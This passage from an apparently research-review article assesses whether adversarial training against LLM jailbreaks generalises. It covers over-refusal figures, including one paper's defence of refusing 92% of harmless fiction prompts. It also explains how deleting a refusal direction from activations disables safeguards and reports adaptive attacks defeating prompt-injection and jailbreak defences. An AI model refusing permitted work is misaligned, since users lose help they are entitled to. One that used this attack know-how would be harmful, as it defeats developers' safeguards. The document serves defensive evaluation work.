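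| AutoDAN | 74.7 | 7.4 | 0.3 |
| GCG | 63.3 | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| GPTFuzz | 51.3 | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| Few-shot | 40.6 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| TAP | 65.5 | 19.3 | 11.2 |
| Multilingual | 34.5 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| CodeChameleon | 25.9 | 22.8 | 8.9 |
| Refusal of harmless borderline requests | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

Even the older, targeted LAT protected against unseen attacks much better than training on jailbreak prompts does. The undefended scores match those in the activation-steering experiment on Mistral 7B in *Steering Beyond the Support*, so the two sets of results probably used the same model and attacks. In that experiment, training on GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz left TAP at 36.7 and few-shot at 16.4. Targeted LAT brought them down to 19.3 and 9.1 without training on any jailbreak. It cut TAP's score by 71%, while R2D2 cut TAP's success by only 9%, although the two studies used different base models and measures.

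Targeted LAT hardly affected CodeChameleon, which kept 88% of its original score. Chen and colleagues tested three other methods that also train on altered activations, and none did much better. Across the four methods and three models, CodeChameleon's score fell from between 22 and 26 to between 19 and 23. Their own target-free LAT cut it to between 6 and 9, which they credit to the variety of their training attacks. The starting point may also matter, because all these methods perturb the activations of plain requests by a limited amount, and the activations of an encrypted request may be too far away to be covered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like every other form of LAT, only explores the neighbourhood of the model's normal activations.

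Chen and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5 7B on the 64 most dissimilar directions protected it as well as training on all 512, and both did much better than training on a single targeted direction. They conclude that variety matters more than number. The result is suggestive, but they don't report a run with 64 directions that were similar to each other, which they would also have needed to separate the two effects.

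Over-refusal varied widely between models. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, targeted LAT raised the refusal rate on harmless borderline requests from 10% to 38%, and target-free LAT raised it to 20%. Sheshadri and colleagues had seen almost no refusals on the same model family with an easier set of harmless requests. Target-free LAT may also have benefited because its training examples and the test questions came from the same collection of borderline requests, though the two sets were separate. Chen and colleagues didn't test any of the methods against human attackers or in long conversations, where LAT had done worst.

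### What "deeper" has been shown to mean

Supporters of LAT hoped it would not only protect against new attacks but also remove the harmful behaviour instead of covering it up. Sheshadri and colleagues tested something close to this by using LAT to improve unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget a subject. They applied it to potentially dangerous biology knowledge in Zephyr 7B. The original model answered 62.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Unlearning alone cut this to 37.4%, and unlearning with LAT cut it to 26.9%, so by this test the knowledge had almost gone.

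Then they trained the model repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material, for up to 20 steps. Its score rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Two short texts could not have taught the model so much biology, so it must have kept most of the knowledge. Averaged over all their unlearning experiments, this retraining recovered 75% of the lost performance without LAT and 60% with it, so LAT made the knowledge harder to bring back but didn't remove it. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that LAT removes the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour.

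Looking directly at the activations gives a similar answer. Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its activations, which researchers can estimate by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Anyone with access to a model's internals can then delete that direction from every activation $x$ as the model runs:

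$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and the subtraction leaves $x$ with no component along it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* applied this attack to three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat. With the refusal direction deleted, the original model refused 20.4% of harmful requests, the version with untargeted LAT refused 16.9%, and the version with adversarial training on embeddings refused 38.1%. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, so LAT gave no detectable protection against this attack, while embedding training nearly doubled the refusal rate.

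LAT made refusal more concentrated, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over many directions and so make it harder to remove. Two directions accounted for 74% of the variation in how the LAT model's activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. The direction taken from the LAT model was also the most effective at switching off refusals in the other two models. LAT had given the model a clearer internal signal for refusing, which was easier to find and remove. This matters mainly for open models, since the attack needs access to the activations. The study covers only one small model and the untargeted form of LAT.

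The experiments show that LAT is "deeper" in that its training attack acts further inside the model and its protection covers more attacks from outside. They don't show that the harmful ability is gone, or that refusal has become harder to switch off from within. The wider protection is still useful to a developer who can't list the next jailbreaks, and LAT is the strongest case so far of a repair that covers failures that weren't in the training data. But its harmful training examples still start from openly harmful requests, and the attacks that beat it most often were conversations and disguises in which the request didn't look harmful.

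## Do repeated rounds of attack and retraining make new jailbreaks harder to find?

Repeated rounds make new jailbreaks harder to find. Two projects timed human attackers. After several rounds, finding a failure took about twice as long in one project and four times as long in the other. But attackers in both projects were still finding new failures after the last round, and automated attackers have kept finding them too.

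Reports often confuse three possible results of repeated attack and retraining. Old attacks may stop working permanently. New attacks may take more time, skill or computation to find. New attacks may also run out, so that even a determined attacker finds none. A developer can easily check old attacks by replaying them. Measuring how hard new ones are to find requires attacking the updated model again and recording the effort. Showing that attacks have run out is much harder, because a search may fail only because its method is weak. For example, GCG had almost stopped working on R2D2 while TAP still succeeded on six requests in ten.

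### Do old attacks stay fixed?

Repeated rounds of attack and retraining mostly do make new jailbreaks harder to find. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta describes red-teaming exercises with more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Meta used data from each exercise for further training, then tested the next candidate model on the prompts that had produced violating answers. On average, the new model handled 90% of them safely. The other 10% still worked despite the training.

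Microsoft used a similar loop for Phi-3, a family of small open models with between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes it as a "break-fix" cycle. One team assembled safety data and fine-tuned the model, a separate red team attacked it, and the red team's findings shaped the next round of training data. The red team posed both as users who simply asked for harmful content and as users who tried encodings, public jailbreaks and gradually escalating conversations. After several rounds, harmful answers to the red team's prompts had fallen by 75% on average.

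That figure compares only the start and the end, so it doesn't show what each round added. The prompts behind it also came from the team whose findings had guided the training. The improvement against jailbreaks looks smaller on other tests. In one, GPT-4 played a user who tried over several turns to get the model to abandon its safety training. The Phi-3 models gave at least slightly harmful answers in 10.7% to 12.3% of these conversations, compared with 15.0% for Phi-2, an older Microsoft model. The gap was much larger on the plainly harmful prompts in XSTest, where Phi-2 refused only 1.5% and the Phi-3 models refused between 75% and 96.5%. The two generations differ in other ways too, so safety training may not account for all of either gap.

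Rewording requests in the past tense also jailbroke Phi-3-Mini. Microsoft's red team attacked a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, by hand in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The model resisted well-known jailbreaks in all four languages, but a role-play spread over several turns still produced violent content and hate speech in each.

Automated rounds also fix old attacks reliably. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) set an attacking model against a defending one for two rounds. The attacker started with strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten papers on jailbreaking. The defender was a version of Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting. CodeAttack, a method from one of the ten papers that hides a request in a programming task, succeeded against the original defender 68.5% of the time and never after one round of retraining. The other attacks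 that Wang and colleagues retested from the papers worked 4% of the time or less at the start and never after two rounds.

Retraining can also undo earlier fixes, because a model fine-tuned on new examples may forget what it learned from old ones. To limit this, Wang and colleagues retrained the original defender in each round instead of the latest version.

### Timing human attackers

The most careful measurement of how much effort it takes to find new attacks predates ChatGPT. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to know whether adversarial training could remove rare failures from a system where one failure would be a catastrophe. They used injury to a fictional character as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. Their system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth without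 injuring anyone.

One language model wrote candidate sentences, and a second model, a classifier, rejected any that seemed to contain an injury. Ziegler and colleagues retrained only the classifier. They attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote story endings that contained an injury but that the classifier accepted.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those endings, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier also accepted.
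3. Contractors wrote more endings with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. The three rounds added about 19,000 examples, which replaced the same number of ordinary ones, so every classifier trained on 166,210 examples. Contractors then attacked the original and final classifiers, and the researchers recorded the average time they took to find each failure.

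| | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors using the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Contractors without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Contractors took about twice as long to find attacks after the training. Without the attack tool, they took an estimated 2.2 times as long (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The tool cut their time by about a third on the original classifier and two-fifths on the final one, which offset much of the gain from training.

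Some of the protection carried over between rounds. Each successive classifier took longer to break with the tool, including those trained before any tool-written examples existed. The final classifier also correctly classified most of the examples that earlier ones had misclassified.

Ziegler and colleagues also found that examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones almost as often. Most of the remaining failures had therefore been there from the beginning. Training had removed others without creating many new ones, which counts against the common worry that each fix creates a new weakness somewhere else.

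Testing on ordinary stories would have missed all of this, because the original classifier did about as well on them as the final one. Among about 100,000 new examples from the system's normal use, 2,447 contained an injury, and each of the four classifiers missed two or three of those.

The times also depend on who is attacking. The contractors' successes against the final classifier tended to be borderline cases, such as text implying that a character had already died. Researchers using the tool themselves found more blatant failures that described injuries directly, partly because they searched differently. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues thought many of its failures came from poor understanding of the text. They expected a larger model to do much better but to remain in "qualitatively the same situation".

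To measure how hard it was to find new attacks on Llama 2, Meta used a less controlled method, counting how many prompts that triggered a violating answer each red-teamer created per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so the average time to find one such prompt rose from about 33 minutes to about 2 hours 13 minutes.

This is a bigger gain than Redwood's, but the evidence is weaker. Meta doesn't give the number of rounds or any margin of error, and it doesn't say whether equally skilled people attacked the early and late versions. According to the red-teamers' notes, early models often gave harmful content without comment. Slightly later ones warned that the content was inappropriate but still provided it, and the latest versions no longer did this. Asking for a song or a poem, or wrapping a request in positive and empowering language,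 also reliably worked on early models. These are recognisable kinds of attack, and a developer can train against each one once someone has described it.

A rate of one success every two hours is a poor predictor of how quickly a particular determined attacker will succeed. In the Scale AI test, experienced red-teamers needed less than 20 minutes on average for each successful attack on defended versions of Llama 3 8B, even though Meta had the benefit of the Llama 2 rounds when it trained the newer model. The two tests counted successes differently, so their times aren't directly comparable.

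### Attackers that learn

Human attackers are expensive, so a project that relies on them can afford only a few rounds. *MART* replaced them with an attacking model that learned from its successful attacks in each round. A separate reward model scored the target model's answers for safety, and these scores determined which attacks had worked and which answers were good enough to train the target on. After each round, the project tested the target on two fixed sets of prompts and on the attacker's newest prompts. The table shows the share of answers that the reward model scored as unsafe.

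| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same human writers | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Harmful prompts collected by Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the attacking model | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Most of the gain on the fixed prompts came in the first two rounds. The attacker's new prompts worked slightly more often in the second round than in the first, and then their success rate fell by about two-thirds over the last two rounds. A developer who watched only the fixed prompts would have seen steady progress in round 2, even though new attacks had not become harder to find.

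Because the reward model helped choose the training data, its scores also overstate the improvement. By those scores, unsafe answers to the held-out prompts fell by 84.7%. Human raters found that the rate of unsafe answers fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a little more than half. The human ratings still show a real improvement, but some of what the target learned was probably how to satisfy the reward model.

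*MART* also tried generating attacks with GCG instead of the learned attacker. GCG's strings drew the most harmful answers of any method in round 1, but became less effective after one round of fine-tuning. Training on them brought only a mediocre improvement against human-written prompts. R2D2's training on GCG had similar limits.

Wang and colleagues measured their attacker before and after it trained against each version of the defender. The attacker had eight tries at each of 100 harmful requests that neither model had trained on, and the table shows the share of requests on which at least one try succeeded.

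| Version of the defender | Attacker before training against it | Attacker after training against it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 73% |
| After one round | 4% | 9% |
| After two rounds | 7% | Not tested |

The first round of retraining cut the attacker's success rate from 73% to 4%, but the attacker had not yet adapted to the retrained defender. After it adapted, its success rate rose to 9%, still far below 73%, so new attacks had become much harder for this attacker to find. The second round of retraining lowered the rate only from 9% to 7%, a difference of two requests.

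Retraining changed which kinds of attack worked. Fiction and role-play had been the most common strategy against the original defender, accounting for about a quarter of successful attacks, but accounted for less than 5% against the retrained one. The attacker had moved to neutral technical language (about 24%) and indirect or hypothetical questions (about 22%). One of its new strategies, which none of the ten papers had described, split a harmful request into several technical questions that sounded innocent. This resembles the multi-turn attacks that work well against other defences. Retraining had largely removed the attacks with a recognisable form, and most of the remaining ones hid their harmful purpose, as past-tense questions do.

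The results on attacks from outside the project were mixed. Four of the five barely worked against the original defender, which left little room for improvement. The fifth was a published attack that its operator adapts to each model. According to a rule-based judge, it succeeded 100% of the time against the original defender, 96% after one round and 38% after two. A language-model judge rated most of its results against the original as failures, so the true rates are uncertain. The project's attacker also became more dangerous to models outside the contest. Its success rate against the LAT version of Llama 3 8B, which it never trained against, rose from 39% to 60%.

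The retrained defender scored as well on average as the original on tests of general ability, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 68% on school mathematics problems and from 60% to 54% on following instructions. Large gains on one of the coding tests offset these losses in the average.

### CHASE and its third round

The attackers in *MART* and in the project by Wang and colleagues started from prompts or strategies that people had written. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, gave theirs none. It rewrote harmful requests, and reinforcement learning rewarded each rewrite according to the answer it got from the target, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

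$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}$$

$S_{\text{bypass}}$ is 0 if the target refuses, and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing the answer is. $I_{\text{intent}}$ is another model's rating of how well the answer fulfils the original request. The reward multiplies the two scores, so an attacker can't earn a high reward by changing the request into something harmless. The researchers then trained the target to refuse the successful rewrites, first with reinforcement learning and then by fine-tuning it on its own best refusals and on ordinary conversations.

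They repeated this for three rounds. After each round, they tested the target against five attacks not used in training: PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, PAP and translation into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. The table shows StrongREJECT scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the five unseen attacks | 47.9 | 27.2 | 16.2 | 11.5 |
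| Total reduction | – | 43.2% | 66.1% | 76.0% |
| Share of requests where CHASE's own attacker avoided a refusal | – | 51% | 62% | 76% |
| Mean score of CHASE's own attacker | – | 47 | 24 | 22 |

The gains shrank each time, from 20.7 points to 11.0 to 4.7. The attacker got past refusals more often, but the answers it obtained became less specific and less convincing. Its average score halved in the second round and barely changed in the third. On these figures, retraining made useful answers much rarer at first, then had less effect.

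The figures for the second and third rounds need independent checking because they are unusually regular. The researchers tested each attack on two sets of 100 harmful requests. In the first round, results differed between the sets, with AutoDAN's score falling by 51% on one and 75% on the other. In each later round, every attack's score fell by the same proportion on both sets, to within one percentage point. For translation, the average convincingness of the answers is also identical to two decimal places in all three rounds, on both sets. Separate tests of separately trained models would normally vary more. The 43.2% reduction after one round is therefore safer to rely on than the 76.0% reduction after three.

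A first-round experiment tested whether training on PAIR would protect against its close relative TAP, which the activation-steering results on Mistral 7B had left open. Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated their training with successful PAIR prompts in place of their own CHASE rewrites. PAIR's score fell by 87% on one set of requests and 72% on the other, but TAP's fell by only 9% and 13%. Training on the CHASE rewrites cut TAP's score by 46% and 54%, and PAIR's by 28% and 20%. Across all five attacks, the varied CHASE rewrites reduced scores by an average of 43.2%, against 28.6% for the PAIR prompts.

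Markasserithodi and colleagues present this wider protection as a departure from earlier work, which they say typically trained and tested on the same kind of attack. They wrongly give R2D2, CAT and CAPO as examples. Mazeika and colleagues tested R2D2 against fifteen attacks, and Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT and CAPO against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The experiment with PAIR prompts is a useful addition because it changes only the training attacks.

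The first round also made the target less useful. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the worst losses in mathematics, science and the humanities. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it refused more than half of XSTest's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It also refused 92% of the harmless prompts set in games or fiction, which Markasserithodi and colleagues defend as a reasonable tradeoff because most jailbreaks in circulation use some kind of pretence. Even so, a collection of hand-written role-play jailbreaks still succeeded 27.8% of the time. Translation attacks on one set of requests became more successful after training, although their score only rose from 4.0 to 11.5, which is still low. The paper doesn't report how the second and third rounds affected usefulness.

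### Have new attacks ever run out?

*MART* came closest to stopping because its attacker could no longer find new jailbreaks. By the fourth round, only about 10% of the attacker's new prompts still produced unsafe answers, which left too few examples to train on for a fifth. The researchers suggested that further progress would need other sources of attacks, such as GCG or human red-teamers. The attacker had learned to write prompts similar to its earlier successes, and nobody tested whether a different one would have done better.

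The choice of attacker can matter more than the number of rounds. Before settling on a final design, Wang and colleagues tried an ordinary chat model with seven billion parameters as the attacker. After training, it succeeded on only 8% of requests against the original defender. A seven-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step reached 52%, and larger reasoning models reached more than 70%. A developer who had only the ordinary chat model would have concluded that the original defender was already fairly secure. The 7% success rate at the end of the second round is limited in the same way, because it comes from one attacker built from a model released in early 2025.

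Researchers have tested this in the board game Go, where a program's moves are easy to score and adversarial training doesn't make it less helpful. KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human, loses to opponents who trick it into misjudging a group of stones that forms a loop, a trap that amateurs easily learn to avoid. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained KataGo against this trick for nine rounds, updating the program and its adversary in turn. By the end, the program lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries from earlier rounds. They then trained a new adversary that had never met the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. It won 81% of games with another form of the loop trick when the program used a moderate amount of search before each move. When the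 program searched half as much, the new adversary learned to win sooner than the original adversary had against the program before adversarial training, so the nine rounds had not made attacks harder to learn at that level of search. Beating a program that searched more did take more computation. But even with 128 times as much search as in the 81% result, the program lost 42% of its games to the last adversary in the nine-round series.

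None of the three projects that used automated attackers on language models trained a fresh attacker against the final model in this way. Their last-round figures therefore measure the final model's resistance only to an attacker that took part in the training, or to standard attack programs, and a fresh attacker could do better. Go is also the easier case, because a player chooses from a limited set of legal moves, whereas a person attacking a language model can write anything.

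### Fixing each jailbreak faster

If attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, a developer can still reduce the damage by shortening the time each one works. Peng and colleagues proposed this as an alternative to seeking a model that resists every jailbreak, partly because people had publicly broken representation rerouting and other strong defences within hours of release. Their system monitors for successful jailbreaks and tries to block the whole class of attack after one example.

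Peng and colleagues took one successful jailbreak from each of six kinds of attack and had a language model describe its strategy and write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They fine-tuned their input filter on the imitations and ordinary user prompts, then set its threshold so that it blocked about as many ordinary prompts as before. The chat model didn't change, so this method can't cause the loss of mathematical or reasoning ability that other retraining has caused.

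After one example of each kind, the filter cut attack success more than 240-fold on new requests and more than 15-fold on altered attacks. It depended heavily on the imitations. When Peng and colleagues gave the filter only repeated copies of the single example, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with 1.3% with the full set of imitations. The quality of the imitations mattered less than their number. Generating them with the strongest model (405 billion parameters) instead of the weakest (8 billion) cut the remaining successes by about 40%.

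They also tried four defences that needed fewer resources. In one, a language model wrote search patterns to match the text of known jailbreaks. These patterns cut the success of the original attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered attacks than the filter did, because a small change in wording can avoid a fixed pattern.

The filter blocked very few additional ordinary prompts. Peng and colleagues point out that this is partly because the ordinary prompts used in training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. The filter might block more ordinary prompts of a different kind.

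Rapid response also relies on someone noticing the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can identify harmful answers after the chat model gives them, for example through slower checks or human review. They suggest rewarding people who report jailbreaks, which would work best if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use the same methods as malicious users. The attackers in their tests didn't know how the defence worked. An attacker who did could look for weaknesses in the filter, and the chat model behind it would be as easy to jailbreak as before.

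The value of a fast fix depends on how much harm an attacker can do before it arrives. If misuse requires many exchanges over days or weeks, or if attackers usually test a jailbreak on minor requests first, a developer has time to respond. Peng and colleagues conclude that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single answer could directly cause serious harm.

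## How can a developer tell a general fix from a patch?

A developer can tell a general fix from a patch by testing the retrained model on attacks it has never trained on, starting with those close to the training data and moving further away. The developer also has to check that the model hasn't simply started refusing more, and that the scores are reliable.

### A test plan in four steps

The four degrees of novelty give the order of the tests. Each step costs more than the one before.

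| Step | Test | A pass shows | A failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New requests | The jailbreak from training, with harmful requests that training left out | The model learned to handle the jailbreak, beyond the particular requests it saw | The model memorised its training prompts, or the training was too light |
| 2. Altered variants | The same trick in a different form, such as another cipher or story | The fix covers the trick and not just one wording of it | A small edit brings the attack back |
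| 3. Withheld families | Attacks that work on a different principle | Protection reaches attacks that the developer didn't train on, so the fix is more than a patch | The fix is a patch for one family, and the next new family will probably work |
| 4. Adaptive attackers | People and programs that know about the fix and look for ways round it | Getting round the fix is expensive, at least for attackers with that skill and budget | A determined attacker can get through, however well the model did at steps 1 to 3 |

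Few results will be clear passes or failures. R2D2 removed 92% of GCG's successes and 9% of TAP's, and both are improvements. The developer should therefore decide before training how large a reduction counts as a pass at each step, because it is easy to find a reason afterwards why 30% is enough.

The developer should also run each step on three models: the model before the fix, the model after it, and a control trained on the same harmful requests in plain form, with no jailbreaks. If the control does just as well against a withheld family, the benefit came from extra refusal training, and the jailbreak data added nothing. This can easily happen, as it did with *AttentionSwitch*. Without the control, a developer could mistake a one-off gain from more refusal training for evidence that its jailbreak examples generalise.

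Every test should also include plain requests, without a jailbreak, as a baseline for measuring how much a jailbreak raises the success rate. The AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports this difference as a "Resilience Gap", the fall in a system's safety score under jailbreak attack. All 39 models tested scored lower under attack than on their ordinary safety rating.

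### Withholding attack families

Step 3 only works if the developer sets some families aside before training begins. Once a model has trained on every known family, the developer would have to retrain it to measure how it would have done without one of them. Choosing the test families after training is also risky, because by then the developer knows roughly what the model is good at.

To withhold a family of jailbreaks from training, a developer has to search all the training data for it, including data from earlier versions of the model. Public safety datasets mix many kinds of jailbreak, and a language model that writes imitations of one attack may drift into another. The developer should also withhold several families, since the family-by-family tests on Mistral 7B showed that a description of two attacks is a poor guide to whether protection against one will carry over to the other.

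A developer can rotate the withheld family and still train the released model on every family it knows. With six families, it trains six trial models, each missing a different one, and records how well each resists the family it missed. It then trains the final model on all six. The average of the six results is a rough estimate of how well the final model will resist a seventh family. The estimate will be too optimistic if the seventh is less like the six than they are like each other. This is likely, since new jailbreaks often spread because existing defences weren't designed to stop them.

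A withheld family also stops being a fair test of generalization once its results guide further training, even if the model never trains on its prompts. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model on different mixtures of data, tests each on 100 prompts from a withheld family, and releases the one with the lowest attack success rate. If all five have a true rate of 10%, the lowest measured rate will average about 6.5% by chance. Any real differences between the versions make the problem worse, because the developer is then selecting for resistance to that particular family. The released version's score no longer predicts how it will do against a family that had no part in the choice.

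The same thing happens more slowly when a developer sees a poor result on a family, thinks about why, and adds data to address it. This is a sensible way to improve the model, but the family then counts as seen, and the developer needs another for its final test. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about automated attacks, which they say developers should not treat as a target for their defences. New jailbreaks that appear in public after training ends are useful fresh tests, as long as the developer tests on them before training on them.

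### Old test prompts

Developers can also make a test uninformative without knowing it, when public test prompts end up in the training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of this in ten guardrail models, which screen prompts as Peng and colleagues' input filter does. Young tested them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones created for the study, and counted both blocking a harmful prompt and allowing a harmless one as accurate.

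Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. All ten models did worse on the new prompts.

Young suggests, but doesn't show, that the models had trained on some of the public prompts. The new prompts may just have been harder. About half of them disguised a harmful request as research or business, which Young chose partly because it resembles what real attackers do. With only 145 prompts, each accuracy figure on the new set has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

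The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which affects the comparison. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless. The study's diagram includes 500 ordinary conversations among the public prompts, but its description of the analysis omits them. If the analysis included them, 600 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, and a guardrail that let everything through would score 46% on the public set and 7% on the new one without having memorised anything. This difference can't explain most of Qwen3Guard's fall, because even under the assumptions most favourable to that guardrail, its detection rate for harmful prompts fell by at least 47 percentage points.

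IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, and Young considers it the best at generalising. A small gap is a good sign only if the scores are high, because a model that does badly on both sets can also have a small gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was also one of two guardrails that sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it.

Some testers now keep their prompts private so that they stay out of training data. Gray Swan, the company behind CYGNET, does this with the benchmark prompts for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. A developer can do the same with its withheld families, but it must also keep them from its own training teams.

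### How many attempts and how many trials

A low success rate per attempt can hide a high risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a $1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. The chance first exceeds 50% at the 35th attempt.

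The formula assumes that every request has the same 2% chance each time. A 2% average could also come from an attack that always works on 2% of requests and never on the rest, in which case 100 attempts would succeed on no more requests than one attempt would. Real models fall somewhere in between. If every WildJailbreak prompt had Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average single-answer success rate of 11.5%, almost all of them would work within 64 independent tries, but fewer than half did when Gupta and colleagues tried them. A developer should therefore measure success at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, instead of calculating one from another.

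Published rates are measured in different ways, even within one organisation. Gray Swan's figures for chemical and biological misuse give the chance of a break in one attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical test. For prompt injection, Gray Swan counts a model as broken if any of 15 attacks succeeds, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and the best score was 2.3%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The two scores are not directly comparable, because 2.3% within 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.16% per attempt if the attempts were independent. iAfrica also reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

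The other calculation concerns tests that find no failures at all. Suppose a developer runs 100 independent trials after a fix and none of them succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, and the usual way to say how far above is to find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

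If an attack never succeeds in 100 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, so a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a success to rule out a rate above 0.1%. An attack with a 3% success rate has about a 5% chance of going unnoticed in the developer's 100 trials, and about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in an attacker's next 100.

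The limit covers only attacks like the ones in the trials. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI describes trying 1,000 random combinations of more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques against each of four leading models. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It found 63 on xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of thumb, up to 0.3% of such combinations could still be universal jailbreaks on the last two models, and this limit doesn't apply to other techniques.

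### Attackers who know the defence

Step 4 replaces a fixed sample of attacks with an attacker who adapts to the defence, which can completely change the results. The clearest example is *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, which tested 12 defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues built four kinds of attack, three automated and one that relied on people, and for each defence chose the one they thought most likely to work. They adapted it to the defence, ran it with a lot of computation, and checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just exploited flaws in the scoring.

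| Defence | Main threat | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching (changes to the prompt) | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO (an optimised safety prompt) | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Representation rerouting (training) | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign (training) | Prompt injection | 96% |
| StruQ (training) | Prompt injection | Every case |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor (filters) | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
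| PIGuard (filter) | Prompt injection | 71% |
| MELON (a second run to check for hijacking) | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| Data Sentinel (a hidden test phrase) | Prompt injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |

The reported attack success rate was 2% for MetaSecAlign on a fixed set of attacks, and as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MELON's result shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing the defence. The attack worked 76% of the time without that knowledge, partly by luck, and knowing exactly how MELON worked raised the rate by 19 points.

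Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition in which more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. On a selection of those scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the participants. The 100% counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, so it doesn't measure what one person could do, but it does describe the situation a company faces when it releases a model to the public.

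Representation rerouting is the clearest example of how much a defense's apparent generality depends on the attacker. In the Scale AI test, standard automated attacks rarely broke it, and people broke it about half the time. The adaptive attack succeeded on every HarmBench request. The three tests used different methods and judges, but a developer that had run only the standard automated attacks would have thought its fix was nearly complete.

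The study is limited evidence about retraining, because only two of the 12 defences, RPO and representation rerouting, dealt mainly with jailbreaks, and it tested neither R2D2 nor LAT. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that only training that optimises attacks as it goes has produced meaningful robustness, against the kinds of attack it uses. Their results fit the first claim, but for the second they rely on earlier work with image models.

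They set a severe standard by assuming an attacker with a large amount of computation, because they want to know whether anyone can break a defence, not how hard it is. This is normal in computer security, where a system that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day does not count as secure. It is the right standard where one harmful answer could contribute to mass casualties, or where a successful attacker gains enough to justify the computation, for example by hijacking an AI agent with access to a company's accounts. It also makes sense where a single jailbreak works on many requests and its finder can publish it, since others can then use it without repeating the search.

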